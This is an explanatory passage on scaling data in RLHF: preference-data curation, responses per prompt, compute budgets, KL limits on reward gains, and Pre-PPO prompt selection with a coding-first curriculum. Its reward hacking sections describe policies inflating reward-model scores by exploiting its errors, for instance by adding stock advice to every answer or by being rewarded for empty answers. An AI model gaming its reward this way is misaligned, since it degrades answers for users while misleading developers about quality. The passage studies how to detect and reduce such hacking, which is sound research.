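Hou and colleagues call this an effect of prompt diversity, but they varied only the number of questions, all from one mathematics dataset. Labels for right and wrong solutions are also less noisy than human preferences. Adding more preference data may help little if nobody checks it. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that 12 million uncurated preference pairs gave almost no gain over an initial set, while curated pairs brought steady improvement.

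Another way to spend a labelling budget is to make each comparison more informative by using the best of $N$ candidates as one of its two responses. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) recommends a large $N$ when human labels are scarce and more comparisons when labels are cheap. Finding the best candidate by knockout tournament takes $N - 1$ comparisons, because each one eliminates a single candidate. The paper instead gives a maximum of $\log_2 N$, which is the number of rounds. For eight candidates, that is three rounds but seven comparisons. If people have to make these comparisons, a large $N$ saves much less labelling than the paper suggests.

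### More responses for the policy

Hou and colleagues trained the policy using PPO with 1 to 16 responses per prompt. Most of the improvement came between 1 and 4 responses. Going from 4 to 16 raised the average over five tests from 52.3 to 53.0 with a 9-billion-parameter reward model, and from 53.5 to 53.6 with a 32-billion-parameter one. At 4 responses, switching to the larger reward model helped more than quadrupling the number of responses. But runs with more responses also used more computation, so this experiment doesn't show how to divide a fixed amount of computation.

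They also collected more than 200,000 prompts and tested the policy as it trained on them. Its reward rose throughout, while its scores on most reasoning tests rose quickly and then levelled off. They conclude that adding prompts brings little benefit. But they followed models through training instead of comparing pools of different sizes, so longer training could have caused the levelling off.

Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, did fix the budget. They used mathematics problems with verifiable rewards and counted the cost as

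$$C = B_p \cdot n \cdot M,$$

where $B_p$ is the number of problems in a batch, $n$ the number of responses per problem and $M$ the number of updates. Across three models and about 120,000 hours of graphics processor time, the best $n$ rose with the budget and then levelled off. On a set of 6,000 fairly easy problems, it reached 512. It levelled off earlier on hard problems, where many of the extra responses went to problems that the policy never solved.

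Cheng and colleagues attribute the benefit of large $n$ to interference, where an update that helps with one problem can make the policy worse at another. With more responses per problem, the policy improved more evenly across problems. On the easier set, varying $n$ changed the validation reward by 9.2%, while varying $B_p$ changed it by 1.9%.

$B_p$ counts only the problems in one batch, so this doesn't mean that a developer needs few different prompts. When Cheng and colleagues cut the pool from 6,000 problems to 500, the best $n$ fell to 256, and a run with $n = 512$ overfitted. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) kept the total amount of training fixed and repeated smaller sets of mathematics problems more often. Using each problem up to 25 times did no significant harm, but using each one 100 times led to overfitting. 400 problems used 25 times each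 might therefore do about as well as 10,000 used once.

A prompt pool for general RLHF probably has to be larger. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) argues that small pools work when a capable model is trained on problems of suitable difficulty, and that larger pools matter when training has to cover several domains. Chat covers far more kinds of request than mathematics, and its rewards are less reliable.

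### Reward hacking

Reward hacking happens when a policy raises its score by exploiting errors in the reward model instead of giving better answers. Suppose a reward model has learned to give higher scores to answers that advise checking a recent source, which was useful advice in the answer about South Africa's president. The policy might then add this advice to every answer, including a birthday poem, which would raise its reward but make people like the answers less.

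The amount of preference data limits how far optimisation can usefully go. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, study a simplified model in which the true rewards of responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. If a developer has $M$ comparisons and lets the policy move a KL divergence of at most $K$ from its starting point (here $K$ is not the number of responses), the gain in true reward is at most

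$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

Here $p$ is the share of all possible responses that suit a given prompt, so it measures how well comparisons carry over between prompts. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving the policy further can't raise this limit, but it can increase the harm from reward errors. More comparisons help slowly, because going from 10,000 to a million raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 22%. In experiments where a large reward model supplied the true rewards, curves of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

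New prompts for the policy don't add comparisons to $M$, so a developer who trains longer because more prompts are available may move the policy further without improving the evidence about what people prefer.

In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance added 5 million prompts to an existing set of 1 million and trained a model of about 25 billion parameters with PPO. The model's overall test score was 37.7, the same as with the original prompts. Its performance peaked at around step 3,500 and then declined.

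A generative reward model, which is a language model trained to compare answers, scored many of the responses from 0 to 1 by comparing each with a reference answer. A score of 0.5 meant the two were equally good. For mathematics and other reasoning tasks, the reference was a known solution. For other tasks, an ordinary reward model had picked the reference from several responses by the instruction-tuned model.

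About 90% of the new prompts scored above 0.5, which would mean that the policy's responses nearly always beat the references. But when the researchers read the high-scoring responses, they found that a substantial share were worse than the references and contained patterns that inflated the score. Reward hacking was more frequent and more severe at higher scores.

### Pre-PPO

Shen and colleagues concluded that prompts with low scores were harder for the policy and less open to hacking. Their selection method, Pre-PPO, works like this:

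1. Score the policy's responses to the new prompts with the generative reward model.
2. Normalise the scores within each domain, such as mathematics or creative writing, because typical scores differ between domains.
3. Keep the 10% of new prompts with the lowest normalised scores, or about 500,000.
4. Add them to the original million and train again from the instruction-tuned model.

Normalising scores within each domain keeps one low-scoring domain from filling the selection, but it can readmit hacked prompts. Suppose mathematics scores average 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.10, and writing scores average 0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.02. A mathematics prompt at 0.50 is one standard deviation below its domain's average, and a writing prompt at 0.86 is two below. The method therefore selects the writing prompt first, although a score of 0.86 means the response supposedly beat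 the reference by a wide margin.

Bradley-Terry training doesn't guarantee that scores are comparable across prompts, but the scores may still carry some information about which prompts have better responses. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) selected the highest-scoring 30% of responses from a dataset with human ratings, then repeated the selection after subtracting from each score the average for other responses to the same prompt. The subtraction leaves the order within each prompt unchanged, but it made the selected responses less helpful for all six reward models in the main test, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a 0-to-4 scale. Pre-PPO removes only differences between domains, and its scores have a common reference point at 0.5.

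The gains were modest. On the harder of two test sets, a model of about 150 billion parameters scored 34.0 with the original prompts and 35.1 with Pre-PPO prompts selected using the smaller model. With the smaller model, Pre-PPO and the baseline were about equal until step 2,000. The baseline then levelled off, while Pre-PPO kept improving until step 4,000, as one would expect if its prompts were harder to exploit.

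The main experiments don't test a random 10% of the new prompts, so they don't show whether low scores mattered or whether any small addition would have worked. Keeping 20% or 50% of the new prompts instead of 10% noticeably lowered performance. This may be because higher-scoring prompts do harm, but a larger addition also reduces the original prompts' share of training.

### Mathematics and coding first

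Reward hacking began at different times for different kinds of reward. Test scores on tasks checked by a program kept improving throughout training. Test scores improved until about step 2,800 on tasks scored against known solutions and until about step 2,100 on tasks scored against selected responses, then fell.

Shen and colleagues therefore also changed the order of the prompts. They first trained on coding alone, because unit tests are hard to exploit, then added mathematics and finally everything else. The smaller model passed the baseline's best coding performance within 1,000 steps. For the larger model, adding this schedule to Pre-PPO raised the overall score on the harder test set from 35.1 to 35.4, so most of the combined gain of 1.4 points came from Pre-PPO. Human raters also preferred the combined method, scoring it 67.6 overall against 64.4 ($p = 0.01$). Among the five skills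 they rated, only the gain in science and mathematics was statistically significant.

The researchers offer a second explanation for both results. They sampled five responses per prompt and measured how much the texts differed. Without a known solution, the generative reward model gave clearly different scores only to responses that differed a lot. Scoring with programs or against known solutions could also separate nearly identical texts, such as two proofs that differ in one step. Training on creative writing and role-play too early may therefore teach the policy coarse differences and make its responses less varied before it learns finer differences.

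Pre-PPO seems to work mainly because it removes creative writing and role-play prompts, where the reward model had no known solution to check against, rather than because the remaining prompts are difficult. When Shen and colleagues put back the mathematics and logic prompts that the filter had removed, overall performance improved slightly, so high scores on those tasks were apparently no reason to drop a prompt.

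### What a low score can mean

A low score doesn't prove that a prompt is good for training, even where high scores are suspect. The task may be hard, the prompt broken or the reward model wrong, as with a large reward gap. If the reference answer to the question about South Africa wrongly names Jacob Zuma, a response that names Cyril Ramaphosa gets a low score. Pre-PPO would then probably keep the question, and PPO would train the policy towards the wrong answer.

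| Cause of the low score | How to recognise it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Hard task | A stronger model or more attempts produce a good answer | Keep the prompt, perhaps with more responses |
| Broken prompt | People can't tell what a good answer would be | Add the missing details or drop it |
| Wrong reward | People judge the low-scoring answer to be good | Correct the reference or the reward model |

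Checking a sample from each domain would show which cause is most common there. Dropping high-scoring prompts doesn't fix the reward model, so the policy can still learn to exploit it on the remaining prompts. Such exploitation can do serious damage when the judge is weak, as happened when one judge rewarded empty answers.

RIP's advice conflicts with Pre-PPO's less than it appears to. RIP keeps prompts whose worst response scores high, and *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025) also found that data with high average scores worked better in preference optimisation than data with low averages. But Pre-PPO measures quality relative to a reference, so a prompt could pass both filters if its responses are consistently good without beating a strong reference. Pre-PPO also adds its selected prompts to a million others, while RIP trains only on the prompts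 it keeps. And DPO needs a useful rejected response for each pair, whereas PPO can learn from each response's reward without forming pairs.

The two methods do conflict on broken prompts, because the film-script fragments that RIP removes could score low enough for Pre-PPO to select them. A developer working with raw user conversations would therefore need to remove such fragments before selecting low-scoring prompts.
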